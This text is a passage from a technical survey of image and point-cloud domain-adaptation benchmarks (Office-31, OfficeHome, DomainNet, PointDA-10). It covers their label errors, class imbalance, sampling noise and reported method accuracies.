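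Scores on these two tasks can rise by only 3.7 and 0.9 points, which would add less than 0.8 points to the six-task average. The two tasks make up a third of that average, so they raise every method's score and narrow the differences between methods. In Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's tests, CAN, a 2019 method that matches source and target features class by class, raised the average from 79.8% to 90.1%, a gain of 10.3 points. On the four tasks that involve Amazon, it raised the average from 70.9% to 85.5%, a gain of 14.7 points.

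The domains are also small enough that a few images can account for a small difference in accuracy. Each DSLR image accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so the source-only model's 99.1% on Webcam→DSLR corresponds to four or five mistakes. On Amazon→DSLR, Meng and colleagues' method scored 97.0% and the best earlier method in their comparison scored 96.6%, a difference of two images.

If the 498 images were independent, an accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 1 point. But there are about three pictures of each object, and a model that fails on one picture of an odd-looking stapler may fail on all three. If a model always got either all or none of an object's pictures right, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. Two methods tested on the same images share some of this sampling error, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than either score. The "±0.2" that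 papers often print beside a result usually describes how much the score varied between repeated training runs. Every run used the same 498 pictures, so that figure does not include the sampling error.

### What an audit of the Amazon domain found

A web crawler collected the Amazon pictures, and online shops often return products that don't match the search term. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen checked the pictures by hand. Some had the wrong label, such as a laptop labelled as a backpack, or showed only something related to the class, such as an icon for an extended warranty. Others contained several objects from the class list. A picture labelled "computer" might mostly show a monitor, so a model that reasonably answers "monitor" is marked wrong. They also found 71 exact duplicates, about 2.5% of the domain.

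Office-31 has two further problems. Some classes cover different objects in different domains. The Amazon desk chairs include many kinds of seat, while the other two domains have only office chairs, and the Amazon bike helmets include motorcycle helmets. Some Amazon pictures also show the product in a real room, so when Amazon is the source, the model has labelled examples that resemble the target.

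Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced 834 of the 2,817 pictures, or 29.6%, with new product pictures from Amazon and called the result Refurbished Office-31. They kept the DSLR and Webcam pictures, where they saw few such problems. They replaced 86.6% of the desktop computer pictures, some of which showed mainboards, and 69.4% of the hole puncher pictures, some of which showed punch cards, but only 3.0% of the printer pictures and 2.1% of the calculator pictures.

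They then ran four adaptation methods on both versions, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows the accuracy in per cent on the two tasks with Amazon as the target, and the average over all six tasks.

| Method | DSLR→Amazon: original | DSLR→Amazon: cleaned | Webcam→Amazon: original | Webcam→Amazon: cleaned | Average: original | Average: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 62.6 | 73.5 | 63.9 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
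| RSDA-DANN | 73.1 | 87.3 | 75.4 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| RSDA-MSTN | 76.5 | 91.7 | 78.3 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 94.9 |
| SymNet | 74.9 | 90.6 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 93.5 |
| CAN | 76.9 | 92.3 | 75.1 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |

With Amazon as the source, cleaning changed little and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. CAN went from 94.9% to 94.4% on Amazon→DSLR and from 95.2% to 92.8% on Amazon→Webcam. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen had predicted that cleaning would matter less with Amazon as the source than as the target. A network can still learn a class if most of its training examples are labeled correctly, but when a test image is mislabeled, a correct answer counts as an error.

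The errors also made the benefit of adaptation look smaller. On DSLR→Amazon, CAN gained 14.3 points over the source-only model with the original pictures and 18.8 with the cleaned ones. One reason may be that bad target pictures harm training as well as scoring, since the methods train on them without labels. The stapler class gives some evidence for this. On Webcam→Amazon, RSDA-MSTN classified 18% of staplers correctly before cleaning and 79% after, a rise of 61 points, although only 36% of the stapler pictures had changed. Even if the method got every replaced picture wrong before and every new one right, pictures that stayed the same must account for at least 24 points of the rise. Before cleaning, the method labelled almost half the staplers as punchers, the class with the punch cards.

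The 834 replaced pictures include duplicates, ambiguous scenes and correctly labelled products in real rooms, so neither their number nor the 15-point gain measures how many labels were wrong. People also chose the new pictures by hand, and these may be easier to recognise. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen tried to match the original mix of images, and the stable results with Amazon as source suggest that they largely succeeded, but those results don't rule out that the new pictures are easier as a target. Cleaning also changed the order of two close methods, moving RSDA-DANN from 0.3 points ahead of SymNet to 0.3 points behind it.

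Not everyone who uses the data has taken the audit into account. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) calls both Office-31 and OfficeHome "inherently clean" and adds label errors artificially, at rates such as 40%, to study how well methods handle them. If 10% of the labels in a domain were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave about 46% wrong. The description is roughly right for DSLR and Webcam but not for Amazon. Even before the audit, *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) mentioned "a lot of noise" in the Amazon pictures as a possible reason for its own method's results. Some researchers have switched to the refurbished version, and *Bures Joint Distribution Alignment with Dynamic Margin for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports results on it. Most comparisons still use the original version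 because the older scores were measured on it.

### OfficeHome's four picture styles

Venkateswara and colleagues introduced OfficeHome in 2017 because they considered the existing datasets too small for training and testing deep networks. It has 65 classes, including alarm clocks, forks, sneakers and exit signs, in four domains. Art contains sketches, paintings and ornaments. Clipart comes from clip-art websites. Product is much like the Amazon domain of Office-31, with pictures from amazon.com that have no background. Real-World contains ordinary photographs.

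According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, a web crawler searched for about 120 kinds of object and returned more than 100,000 images. The makers then removed images that didn't show the object and dropped classes with too few images, which left 15,588. Each class has an average of 60 images per domain, but the smallest Art class has only 15.

In the next table, the first column of accuracies comes from Venkateswara and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on labelled images from each domain and tested it on other images from the same domain. The classifier used features from VGG-F, a small eight-layer network. The last two columns use Meng and colleagues' 2025 results with a ResNet backbone, averaged over the three tasks that have each domain as their target. Because the backbones differ, the useful comparison is the order of the domains within each column.

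| Domain | Smallest class | Trained on the same domain, 2017 (%) | As target, source-only, 2025 (%) | As target, adapted, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 15 images | 45.0 | 54.1 | 70.9 |
| Clipart | 39 images | 54.0 | 39.4 | 58.3 |
| Product | 38 images | 66.4 | 64.0 | 81.0 |
| Real-World | 23 images | 59.7 | 66.8 | 82.4 |

Clipart is by far the hardest target in the last two columns, but with labels from the same domain it was easier than Art. The difficulty therefore lies in transferring from another domain, since the pictures are not especially hard to tell apart. Clip art has outlines and flat colour in place of much of the texture and shading that a backbone pretrained on photographs has learned to use.

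The older results support this explanation. With VGG-F in 2017, Clipart was not yet the hardest target. DANN, an adversarial feature-matching method, averaged 38.0% on tasks with Clipart as the target and 35.8% on those with Art. Stronger backbones later improved results on Art much more than on Clipart, probably because paintings keep more of the shading and texture of photographs. Clipart's relative difficulty therefore depends on the generation of backbone as well as the dataset.

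The smallest Art class has 15 pictures, so a single picture changes the class's accuracy by 6.7 points. A model that never predicts this class loses little plain accuracy, but it can lose up to 1.5 points of class-average accuracy, which weights all 65 classes equally. In Office-31, DSLR has seven pictures of rulers, and misclassifying them all lowers plain accuracy by 1.4 points and class-average accuracy by 3.2. Small classes also cause problems for methods that build pseudo-labels from class averages, such as SHOT, because a few misassigned pictures from a large neighbouring class can distort the average of a 15-picture class. Meng and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each class partly to stop large classes from crowding out small ones.

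Papers disagree about how balanced the classes in Office-31 are. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen call the dataset highly imbalanced, citing classes with 7 and 100 images, while *Learning Sampling Policies for Domain Adaptation* calls its class distribution fairly even. Those two counts come from different domains. Within the Amazon domain, classes range from 36 to 100 images, a moderate imbalance.

The 2017 paper also compared adaptation methods on both datasets. Venkateswara and colleagues' method, DAH, turns each image into a 64-bit code. It matches source and target features by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between them, and it also minimises entropy on the target. With VGG-F, DAH averaged 45.5% on OfficeHome, slightly above DANN's 44.9%, but on Office-31 it scored 73.0%, below DANN's 75.2%.

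Venkateswara and colleagues suggested that adversarial matching ignores classes and so works less well when there are many of them. That is possible, but a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence. DANN did better on five of the 12 OfficeHome tasks, including all three with Art as source, and the two datasets differ in more than their number of classes. These early scores, though now outdated, show that a ranking on one dataset need not hold on the other.

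OfficeHome's labels have had less scrutiny than Amazon's. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *The Office-Home Dataset (cited by 600+ papers) contains hundreds of incorrect labels*, ran error-detection software on the dataset and reported laptops labelled as computers, couches labelled as chairs, and pictures that fit two classes or none. They work for the company that sells the software, and their post gives no exact count. But Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found similar errors by hand in Office-31 and also mention some in OfficeHome. A few hundred errors would be a few per cent of the images, a far smaller share than was replaced in Amazon, so label errors probably explain much less of the missing accuracy on OfficeHome.

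### Versions with new domains or different classes

Office-31 has both easier and harder variants. Office-Caltech, which keeps ten of its classes and adds a fourth domain, is even easier than the original. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen built the harder Modern Office-31, which keeps Webcam and the cleaned Amazon pictures but replaces DSLR, a near-copy of Webcam, with 3,100 untextured computer renderings of the same 31 classes. This replacement lowered the source-only average with ResNet-50 from 83.2% on Refurbished Office-31 to 46.1%. On the task from renderings to Webcam, source-only accuracy was 8.0%, not far above guessing, and CAN raised it to 89.7%.

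The new domain also reveals differences between methods that a saturated benchmark can hide. The best and worst of the four adaptation methods were 2.4 points apart on the original Office-31 and 8.3 points apart on Modern Office-31. The gap was 15 points on Adaptiope, a new 123-class dataset by Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, where CAN scored 75.2% and the source-only average was 35.5%.

The conference papers that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen surveyed include work on three other variants, in which the source and target may have different classes. In *partial* adaptation, the target lacks some of the source classes. In *open-set* adaptation, the target contains classes that the source lacks. In *universal* adaptation, the method isn't told which classes the domains share.

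These variants test the assumption that both domains contain the same classes in similar proportions, which the standard tasks barely test. Suppose the source has all 65 OfficeHome classes in equal numbers and the target has only 25 of them. By the same reasoning as for the spam filter, a method with perfectly matched features and no source errors will assign 40 out of every 65 target images, or 62%, to classes the target doesn't contain. SHOT's term for varied predictions also pushes images toward these missing classes. An open-set target contains classes that the source lacks. A standard classifier gives every unknown object one of the known labels, so a method also needs a way to decline to answer.

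Differences in class frequencies alone can do similar damage. If we start with a balanced dataset and keep only a tenth of the images for half the classes in the source, and only a tenth for the other half in the target, the first half makes up 9% of the source and 91% of the target. The same method would then misclassify at least 82% of the target.

Adaptiope suits experiments on label shift because each class has exactly 100 images per domain, and researchers can remove as many as they like. The smallest classes in Office-31 have too few images to remove many. The standard versions of Office-31 and OfficeHome are therefore weak tests of label shift, and a method that relies on balanced classes can score well on both.

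### Scores since 2025

Average accuracy on Office-31 has barely changed in years. CAN's published 2019 result was 90.6% with ResNet-50. In 2025, Meng and colleagues reached 91.1% with a ResNet backbone in the harder setting where the source data is unavailable. Sutradhar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation*, reported 90.7% with ConvNeXt-B, a newer and stronger convolutional network.

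The remaining errors are concentrated in one place. The table shows the two 2025 results by task, alongside Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's run of CAN.

| Task | CAN, ResNet-50 (%) | Meng and colleagues, ResNet (%) | Sutradhar and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon→DSLR | 94.9 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Amazon→Webcam | 95.2 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| DSLR→Webcam | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Webcam→DSLR | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
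| DSLR→Amazon | 76.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Webcam→Amazon | 75.1 | 77.0 | 76.0 |

In Meng and colleagues' results, 87% of the remaining error comes from the two tasks that test on Amazon. All three methods stop at about 77% on these tasks, even though they use different backbones and kinds of adaptation, while CAN reached 91% to 92% once the Amazon pictures were clean. The plateau is probably due largely to label errors. A further one-point gain on the original Office-31 could come from better recognition or from a better fit to wrong labels, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

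Accuracy on OfficeHome can still improve, though recent gains have come more from stronger backbones than from better adaptation. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, where every method uses a ResNet, SHOT from 2020 scores 71.8% and their own method, five years later, scores 73.2%. Sutradhar and colleagues reported 84.0% with ConvNeXt-B and list 83.1% for a method that uses the vision-language model CLIP. Clipart remains the hardest target with the stronger backbone. Their method averaged 70.8% on the three tasks with Clipart as the target and 82.6% on those with Art as the target. In *UDA-Bench*, a controlled comparison, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) found that adaptation methods help less when the backbone is more advanced.

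Sutradhar and colleagues describe their method as source-free, but their training objective includes classification error on the source domain, so it is unclear how their 84.0% compares with strictly source-free results. They also tested five backbones on OfficeHome with the same settings, and got 35% with ResNet-50 and 80% with ConvNeXt-B. A ResNet-50 without adaptation does better than 35%, so those settings must have suited it badly, and the 45-point gap greatly overstates the advantage of the newer network.

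The unadapted baseline varies from paper to paper. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives a source-only average of 46.1% for ResNet-50 on OfficeHome, while Meng and colleagues give 56.1% for their ResNet. *AdaTriplet-RA* (2022) lists a source-only accuracy of 68.9% on Amazon→DSLR, and Meng and colleagues list 80.9%. Both tables list 79.7% for DANN, which is a gain of 10.8 points over the first baseline but a loss of 1.2 points against the second, which looks like negative transfer.

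## DomainNet: six kinds of picture and 345 categories

By 2018 many methods scored about 90% on Office-31, which made them hard to tell apart. Peng and colleagues built DomainNet as a harder test, with about 38 times as many images as OfficeHome, five times as many classes and a wider range of picture styles. They also designed it for adaptation from several source domains at once.

### Web searches and a drawing game

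For five of the six domains, Peng and colleagues searched several image search engines for a category name combined with a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting". The searches returned 1.2 million images, many of them irrelevant. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking them. Two annotators looked at each image, and it stayed only if both accepted it. The 423,500 images that passed form Clipart, Infograph (infographics that feature the object), Painting, Real (mostly photographs) and Sketch.

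The sixth domain, Quickdraw, contains doodles by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!". The game stores each doodle as a timed sequence of points. Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with a smooth curve to make an image, and took 500 doodles per category, or 172,500 in total. Hugging Face's *DomainNet* lists all the categories, from aircraft carrier to zigzag. Most are ordinary objects, but a few, such as line and squiggle, suit a drawing game better than photography.

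### Single-source and multi-source tasks

Peng and colleagues put 70% of each domain in a training set and 30% in a test set. Scores therefore measure accuracy on new target pictures, unlike scores under the usual Office-31 protocol. Even the smallest test set has more than 14,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 0.4 points, compared with 1 to 2 points for the DSLR domain of Office-31.

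The six domains give 30 single-source tasks. For each domain, the table shows the average result of an unadapted ResNet-101 on the five tasks with that domain as the source, and its average on the five with that domain as the target.

| Domain | Average images per class | As source (%) | As target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 141 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| Infograph | 154 | 27.4 | 15.3 |
| Painting | 219 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
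| Quickdraw | 500 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Real | 508 | 33.0 | 40.4 |
| Sketch | 204 | 31.4 | 30.5 |

The average over all 30 tasks is 26.5%. Quickdraw transfers badly in both directions, while Infograph is a poor target but a reasonable source.

DomainNet also has six multi-source tasks, each with one domain as the target and the other five as sources. Peng and colleagues compared multi-source methods with two simpler baselines. *Single best* runs an ordinary method from each source separately and reports the highest of the five test scores. This slightly inflates the result, because picking the best source requires target labels. *Source combine* pools the five sources and treats them as one domain.

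### The founding results

Peng and colleagues' own method, M³SDA, trains one classifier per source domain on shared features. While training, it also reduces a distance between the domains:

MD² = Σ_{k=1,2} [ (1/N) Σ_i ‖E(X_i^k) − E(X_T^k)‖ + (1/P) Σ_{i<j} ‖E(X_i^k) − E(X_j^k)‖ ],

where X_i stands for the features of source i, X_T for those of the target, N for the number of sources and P for the number of pairs of sources. With k = 1 the formula compares average features, and with k = 2 it compares the averages of their squares. The first sum pulls each source towards the target, and the second pulls the sources towards one another. A variant, M³SDA-β, gives each source two classifiers. It trains them to disagree on target images and then adjusts the features until they agree again.

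The next table gives accuracies in per cent on the multi-source tasks. The first column of accuracies is the best result of an unadapted ResNet-101 trained on a single source.

| Target | Source-only, best single source | Source-only, five sources combined | M³SDA-β | Target-supervised ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 48.4 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 69.3 |
| Infograph | 22.2 | 13.0 | 26.0 | 34.5 |
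| Painting | 49.4 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 66.3 |
| Quickdraw | 11.1 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 66.8 |
| Real | 54.5 | 51.9 | 62.7 | 80.1 |
| Sketch | 41.0 | 33.7 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.9 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

M³SDA-β gained 9.7 points on average over the combined source-only model, but this probably overstates the benefit of adaptation. Peng and colleagues used AlexNet as the backbone for some methods and much stronger ResNets for others. The combined source-only model scored 38.1% on Painting, 11 points below a ResNet-101 trained on Real alone, so it probably used AlexNet. The average gain of M³SDA-β over the best single-source ResNet-101 was only 4.8 points, even though M³SDA-β trained on five sources.

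M³SDA also uses target labels, which unsupervised adaptation doesn't normally allow. It needs them to measure how accurate each source's unadapted model is on the target, and it gives more weight to the more accurate sources when it combines its classifiers. The weighting raised its score only slightly, from 40.8% with a plain average to 41.5%.

These scores all date from 2018 and 2019. They are now useful mainly for what they show about the dataset, especially its two hardest targets.

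### Negative transfer on Quickdraw

With Quickdraw as the target, M³SDA-β reached 6.3% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the source-only model trained on the combined sources. The source-only model probably had the weaker backbone, so a weaker backbone can't explain this negative transfer. Quickdraw alone accounts for about half of the 20-point gap between M³SDA-β's average accuracy and the target-supervised average.

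Adaptation can improve accuracy on doodles. DAN, an older method that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between source and target features, raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 10.5% to 16.2% on Clipart→Quickdraw. MCD, which introduced the use of two disagreeing classifiers, reached only 3.8% from its best source. M³SDA scored 5.2% without that technique, so the second classifiers were not the main cause of its low accuracy.

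Peng and colleagues don't explain the result, but they do point out that M³SDA, like other methods that match features, can align the wrong classes. This is more likely when few of the initial target predictions are right, as with Quickdraw, where about nine in ten are wrong.

Most of the doodles can be matched to their classes, so ambiguous drawings alone wouldn't explain a low score. A ResNet-101 trained on 350 labelled doodles per class recognised 66.8% of new ones, choosing among 345 classes. A deeper ResNet-152 reached 69.1% and the much older AlexNet 68.0%. Since the choice of network made so little difference, many of the remaining doodles are probably ambiguous. For example, cup, mug and coffee cup are separate classes, and a few quick strokes could fit any of them.

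The target-supervised score may still be too high a standard for adaptation. Players might draw a hurricane as a spiral, and a model trained on labelled doodles would learn that convention. Photographs of storm damage wouldn't teach it, and unlabelled doodles would include many spirals but not their meaning.

### The low ceiling on Infograph

Most of Infograph's difficulty remains even when a model has target labels. A ResNet-101 trained with them reached only 34.5%, and M³SDA-β's 26.0% is three-quarters of that. M³SDA-β's 58.6% on Clipart is 85% of the target-supervised score there, and its 6.3% on Quickdraw is 9%. Accuracy alone would make Infograph look nearly as resistant to adaptation as Quickdraw.

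Infograph's labels are good enough for a model to learn the classes. A ResNet-101 trained on Infograph classified 44.0% of Real pictures correctly, but only 34.5% of Infograph's own test pictures. The test pictures are probably hard to classify individually, because infographics tend to surround an object with text, charts and other objects, and the labelled object may be small. Wrong labels in the test set could also produce this pattern, as they did with Office-31's Amazon pictures.

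### From 20 categories to 345

To see how the number of categories affects adaptation, Peng and colleagues tested several methods on Painting→Real, gradually increasing the number from 20 to 345. All the methods did well at first and then declined, but at different rates. Self-ensembling, which trains a network to match the predictions of a running average of itself on target images, was the best method with few categories and the worst with more than 150. Accuracy also fell steeply on Infograph→Real, Sketch→Clipart and Quickdraw→Clipart.

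Some decline is inevitable, because random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 classes and 0.3% with 345, and a longer list contains more near-synonyms. The change in ranking is more important when choosing a method, because the winner on a dataset with 10 or 31 classes may do badly on a larger one. A plausible reason is that self-ensembling learns from its own predictions on the target, and more of those are wrong when there are more classes. The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of class count, since each new category also added different objects and more training images.

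On the 30 single-source tasks, both MCD and self-ensembling did worse on average than unadapted models with the same backbones. Peng and colleagues suspected that the large number of categories caused this. But the number of categories can't fully explain why M³SDA-β failed on Quickdraw, because the method beat the combined baseline on the other five targets, which have the same 345 categories.

### Label errors, mixed styles and uneven classes

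Even with two annotators per image, many wrong labels remained. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked for them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They scored each image by the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of its class name, then checked random samples by hand at different scores. They judged the share of wrong labels unacceptably high below a score of 0.15, and 7.64% of DomainNet scored below that.

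That figure is not an error rate, because some images below the line have correct labels and some above it don't. CLIP may also give low scores to correct but unusual pictures, such as rough doodles. Still, the figure suggests that the problem is larger than in most similar datasets, since only one of the other four that Teterwak and colleagues examined lost a larger share of its images.

DomainNet's domains also contain images of the wrong type. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted images into natural pictures, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as drawings with flat or simplified texture. They labelled 1,000 images from each DomainNet domain by hand and trained classifiers on similarly labelled web images. In Real, Clipart, Painting and Infograph, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite type. Photographs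 in Clipart make the Real→Clipart task easier than its name implies. The distinction is unclear for some of the 345 classes, such as the Mona Lisa, because a photograph of it is also a picture of a painting.

Class sizes vary widely outside Quickdraw. Painting has 10 pictures of floor lamps and 838 for the class "nail", which Peng and colleagues list among the tools. The nail pictures may include manicures, because a search for "nail painting" would also find those. With a 70/30 split, floor lamps have about three test pictures in Painting.

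The uneven category sizes also create label shift. Floor lamps make up one in 345 Quickdraw doodles but only about one in 7,500 paintings. The SHOT loss term that encourages varied predictions therefore suits Quickdraw as a target but not Painting.

A cleaned release has replaced the original in common use. TensorFlow distributes it, and the GitHub guide for Dassl, a code library for adaptation research, includes instructions to download the cleaned lists of training and test images. The cleaned release has 586,575 images, about 9,400 fewer than the original. Painting lost about 4% of its pictures and Infograph about 3%, while Quickdraw is unchanged. TensorFlow's description includes no reasons for the removals, so it is unclear how many of these images were duplicates and how many had wrong labels. Duplicates would matter most where one copy is in a training set and another in a test set,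 because a model could then classify the test picture correctly by remembering it. Teterwak and colleagues set aside about 45,000 images as suspect, nearly five times as many as were removed for the cleaned release.

### The subset with four domains and 126 classes

Many papers avoid the worst of the label noise by using only part of DomainNet. Saito, Kim and colleagues found the labels of some domains and classes "very noisy" in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy* (2019), so they kept only Real, Clipart, Painting and Sketch and 126 of the 345 classes. This subset, now often called DomainNet-126, also takes much less computing time. Peng and colleagues used more than 21,000 GPU hours for all the experiments in their paper, including those on two smaller datasets.

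Saito and colleagues chose seven of the 12 possible tasks and studied *semi-supervised* adaptation, where the method also gets one or three labelled target images per class. Their method, MME, addresses a weakness of plain entropy minimisation. It represents each class by a prototype, a typical point among the features. The prototypes start out too close to the source features because most labelled images come from the source. MME first moves them towards the target by raising the entropy of its predictions on target images. It then trains the backbone to lower that entropy, so that target features gather around the moved prototypes.

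Without any target labels, MME averaged 40.2% on the seven tasks, compared with 37.2% for the source-only model and 28.5% for plain entropy minimisation. DANN gained only 0.4 points, and two other adaptation methods lost accuracy. With a ResNet-34 and three labels per class, plain entropy minimisation reached 67.6%, close to MME's 68.9%. A model trained on the same labels without the unlabelled images reached 60.0%. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine this few-label setting with source-free adaptation in *Source-free Semantic Regularization Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation*.

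Scores on the subset are much higher than on the full dataset, even without adaptation. In *A Tale of Two Experts* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a source-only ResNet-50 averages 54.7% on the subset's 12 tasks, about twice the 26.5% that Peng and colleagues' ResNet-101 averaged on the full dataset's 30 tasks. Most of the difference comes from leaving out Infograph and Quickdraw. On the 12 tasks among the other four domains, with all 345 classes, the ResNet-101 averaged 44%. The remaining difference of about 11 points comes from the smaller, cleaner set of classes and from differences in training and backbone.

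The protocols also differ. Saito and colleagues scored methods on the same unlabelled target images used in training, whereas Peng and colleagues used a separate test set. The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Yu and colleagues' best method averages 85.2% over 12 tasks but 84.2% over the seven that Saito and colleagues used, a difference larger than the method's 0.2-point lead over its closest rival.

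### Results with vision-language models

Recent progress on the subset has come mainly from using CLIP. Yu and colleagues' method, EXCL, is source-free and pairs a frozen source model with CLIP. It adds a small trainable module to the source model and a trainable text prompt to CLIP. Target images on which the two models agree provide the first pseudo-labels, and further training then increases the models' agreement on the rest.

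EXCL averaged 85.2%, compared with 68.1% for SHOT in the same comparison. All the source-free methods with a vision-language model scored at least 76.7%, while those without one scored at most 68.7%. The next table shows accuracy in per cent for each target, from the least to the most favourable of its three sources.

| Target | Source-only | SHOT | EXCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 53.3–55.3 | 67.7–70.2 | 84.8–85.6 |
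| Painting | 44.6–62.7 | 63.5–67.6 | 82.9–84.3 |
| Real | 59.5–75.3 | 78.0–81.3 | 92.6–93.1 |
| Sketch | 46.2–47.5 | 57.8–61.7 | 78.9–79.3 |

Without adaptation, accuracy on Painting varies by 18 points depending on the source domain, but with EXCL the choice of source changes accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any target. This suggests that EXCL relies mostly on CLIP and the target images to classify the target, and little on the particular source domain.

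Teterwak and colleagues recently compared methods on the full dataset, but for domain generalisation rather than adaptation, with each domain held out in turn as the target. A version of CLIP with no DomainNet training averaged 59.5% over the six targets, well above M³SDA-β's 42.6%, though CLIP's 400 million training images may include pictures much like DomainNet's. Ordinary fine-tuning on the five source domains reduced CLIP's accuracy to 50.5%. The best method, CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, reached 63.6%. A model trained on labelled images from all six domains, which serves as a ceiling for the full dataset, reached 70.4%, still well below the 85.2% that EXCL scores without target labels on the subset.

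## PointDA-10: 3D models and scans of real rooms

Depth cameras and laser scanners measure shape, usually as a *point cloud*, a set of (x, y, z) positions on the surfaces in view. PointDA-10 tests whether a classifier trained on one collection of point clouds works on another. It is the only one of the five benchmarks that doesn't use pictures. In two of its six transfer tasks, the source is computer-drawn furniture and the target is furniture scanned in real rooms. A robot trained in simulation to recognise objects would face the same change.

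### How a network reads a point cloud

Image classifiers rely on a fixed grid of pixels, but the points in a point cloud can be listed in any order and still describe the same object. PointNet, the first deep network to take point clouds directly, applies the same small network to each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. These maximums don't depend on the order of the points. They form a list of typically 1,024 numbers describing the whole object, which a classifier uses to predict its class.

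PointNet doesn't use the relationships between a point and its neighbours, so it captures little local structure, such as the edge of a table. Since 2020, many papers on PointDA-10 have used DGCNN, a later network that repeatedly combines each point's features with those of its nearest neighbours.

### Ten classes from three collections

PointDA-10 has ten classes: bathtub, bed, bookshelf, cabinet, chair, lamp, monitor, plant, sofa and table. Qin and colleagues took examples of each class from three existing collections. ModelNet and ShapeNet contain computer-aided design (CAD) models. ScanNet contains scanned and reconstructed rooms, from which Qin and colleagues cut out objects using boxes that annotators had drawn around them. The cabinets from ModelNet are nightstands, which they relabelled because the two kinds of furniture have almost the same structure.

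The percentages in the table are calculated from their class counts.

| | ModelNet-10 | ShapeNet-10 | ScanNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Clean CAD models | CAD models with more varied shapes | Scans of real objects |
| Points | Chosen to cover the whole surface | Sampled uniformly, so some marginal points may be missing | Noisy and sometimes sparse |
| Missing parts | No | No | Often |
| Training objects | 4,183 | 17,378 | 6,110 |
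| Test objects | 856 | 2,492 | 1,769 |
| Most common training class | Chair, 21% | Table, 34% | Chair, 42% |
| Chairs in the test set | 12% | 27% | 45% |

A transfer task from CAD models to scans therefore mixes at least four shifts. The shapes, the way points are spread over them, and the class frequencies all differ. Scanned objects also lack parts that were blocked from view, so a table may have no legs. A low score doesn't show which of these shifts caused the errors.

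The original files also differed in which axis pointed up. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Domain Adaptation on Point Clouds*, Achituve, Maron and Chechik (2020) rotated the ShapeNet and ScanNet objects to match ModelNet. A network trained only on upright chairs may fail on a chair lying on its back, so part of the original shift was probably only a difference in file conventions.

Sparse scans are also a problem because networks usually expect a fixed number of points, such as 1,024, and copies of existing points make up the shortfall. *Domain Adaptation on Point Clouds via Geometry-Aware Implicits* (2021) includes an example with only 38 distinct points. Copies don't change PointNet's maximum values, but they can distort DGCNN's results, because a point's nearest neighbours may be copies of itself.

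As in the spam-filter example, label shift sets a minimum error for exact feature matching, and here that minimum is high. From ModelNet to ScanNet, a method with perfectly matched features and no source errors would label 21% of the target training objects as chairs, although 42% are chairs. With the shortfalls for tables and cabinets included, at least 34% of the objects would be misclassified. From ModelNet to ShapeNet, the minimum error is 38%, mostly because of tables.

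Even within ModelNet, the class proportions differ between the training and test sets. Most classes have exactly 100 test objects, whatever their share of the training set. A method could estimate the class frequencies perfectly from unlabelled ModelNet training data and still be wrong about those in the test set.

### PointDAN and the 2019 results

Qin and colleagues' own method, PointDAN, matches both parts of objects and whole objects. For the parts, it chooses 64 locations on each object and describes each one by the points around it. It then moves each location x by

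Δx = (1/k) Σ_j w_j (x_j − x),

where the x_j are its k nearest neighbours and a trained layer computes each weight w_j from the difference between their features. The aim is for the locations to settle on structures that both domains share, such as legs and flat surfaces. PointDAN then minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the local features of the two domains.

For whole objects, PointDAN uses MCD, the image method with two disagreeing classifiers. Finally, it trains on pseudo-labels for the 10% of target objects it classifies most confidently. The next table gives the 2019 accuracies in per cent, all measured on separate target test sets with PointNet as the backbone.

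| Task | No adaptation | PointDAN | Target-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet→ShapeNet | 42.5 | 64.2 | 90.5 |
| ModelNet→ScanNet | 22.3 | 33.0 | 53.2 |
| ShapeNet→ModelNet | 39.9 | 47.6 | 86.2 |
| ShapeNet→ScanNet | 23.5 | 33.9 | 53.2 |
| ScanNet→ModelNet | 34.2 | 49.1 | 86.2 |
| ScanNet→ShapeNet | 46.9 | 64.1 | 90.5 |
| Average | 34.9 | 48.7 | 76.6 |

Most of the average gain of 13.8 points came from MCD, the existing image method, which reached 45.3% on its own. Matching local features at fixed locations raised the average only to 45.5%. Letting the locations move and weighting their importance raised it to 47.5%, and pseudo-labels added the last 1.2 points.

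### A constant answer scores 45% on ScanNet

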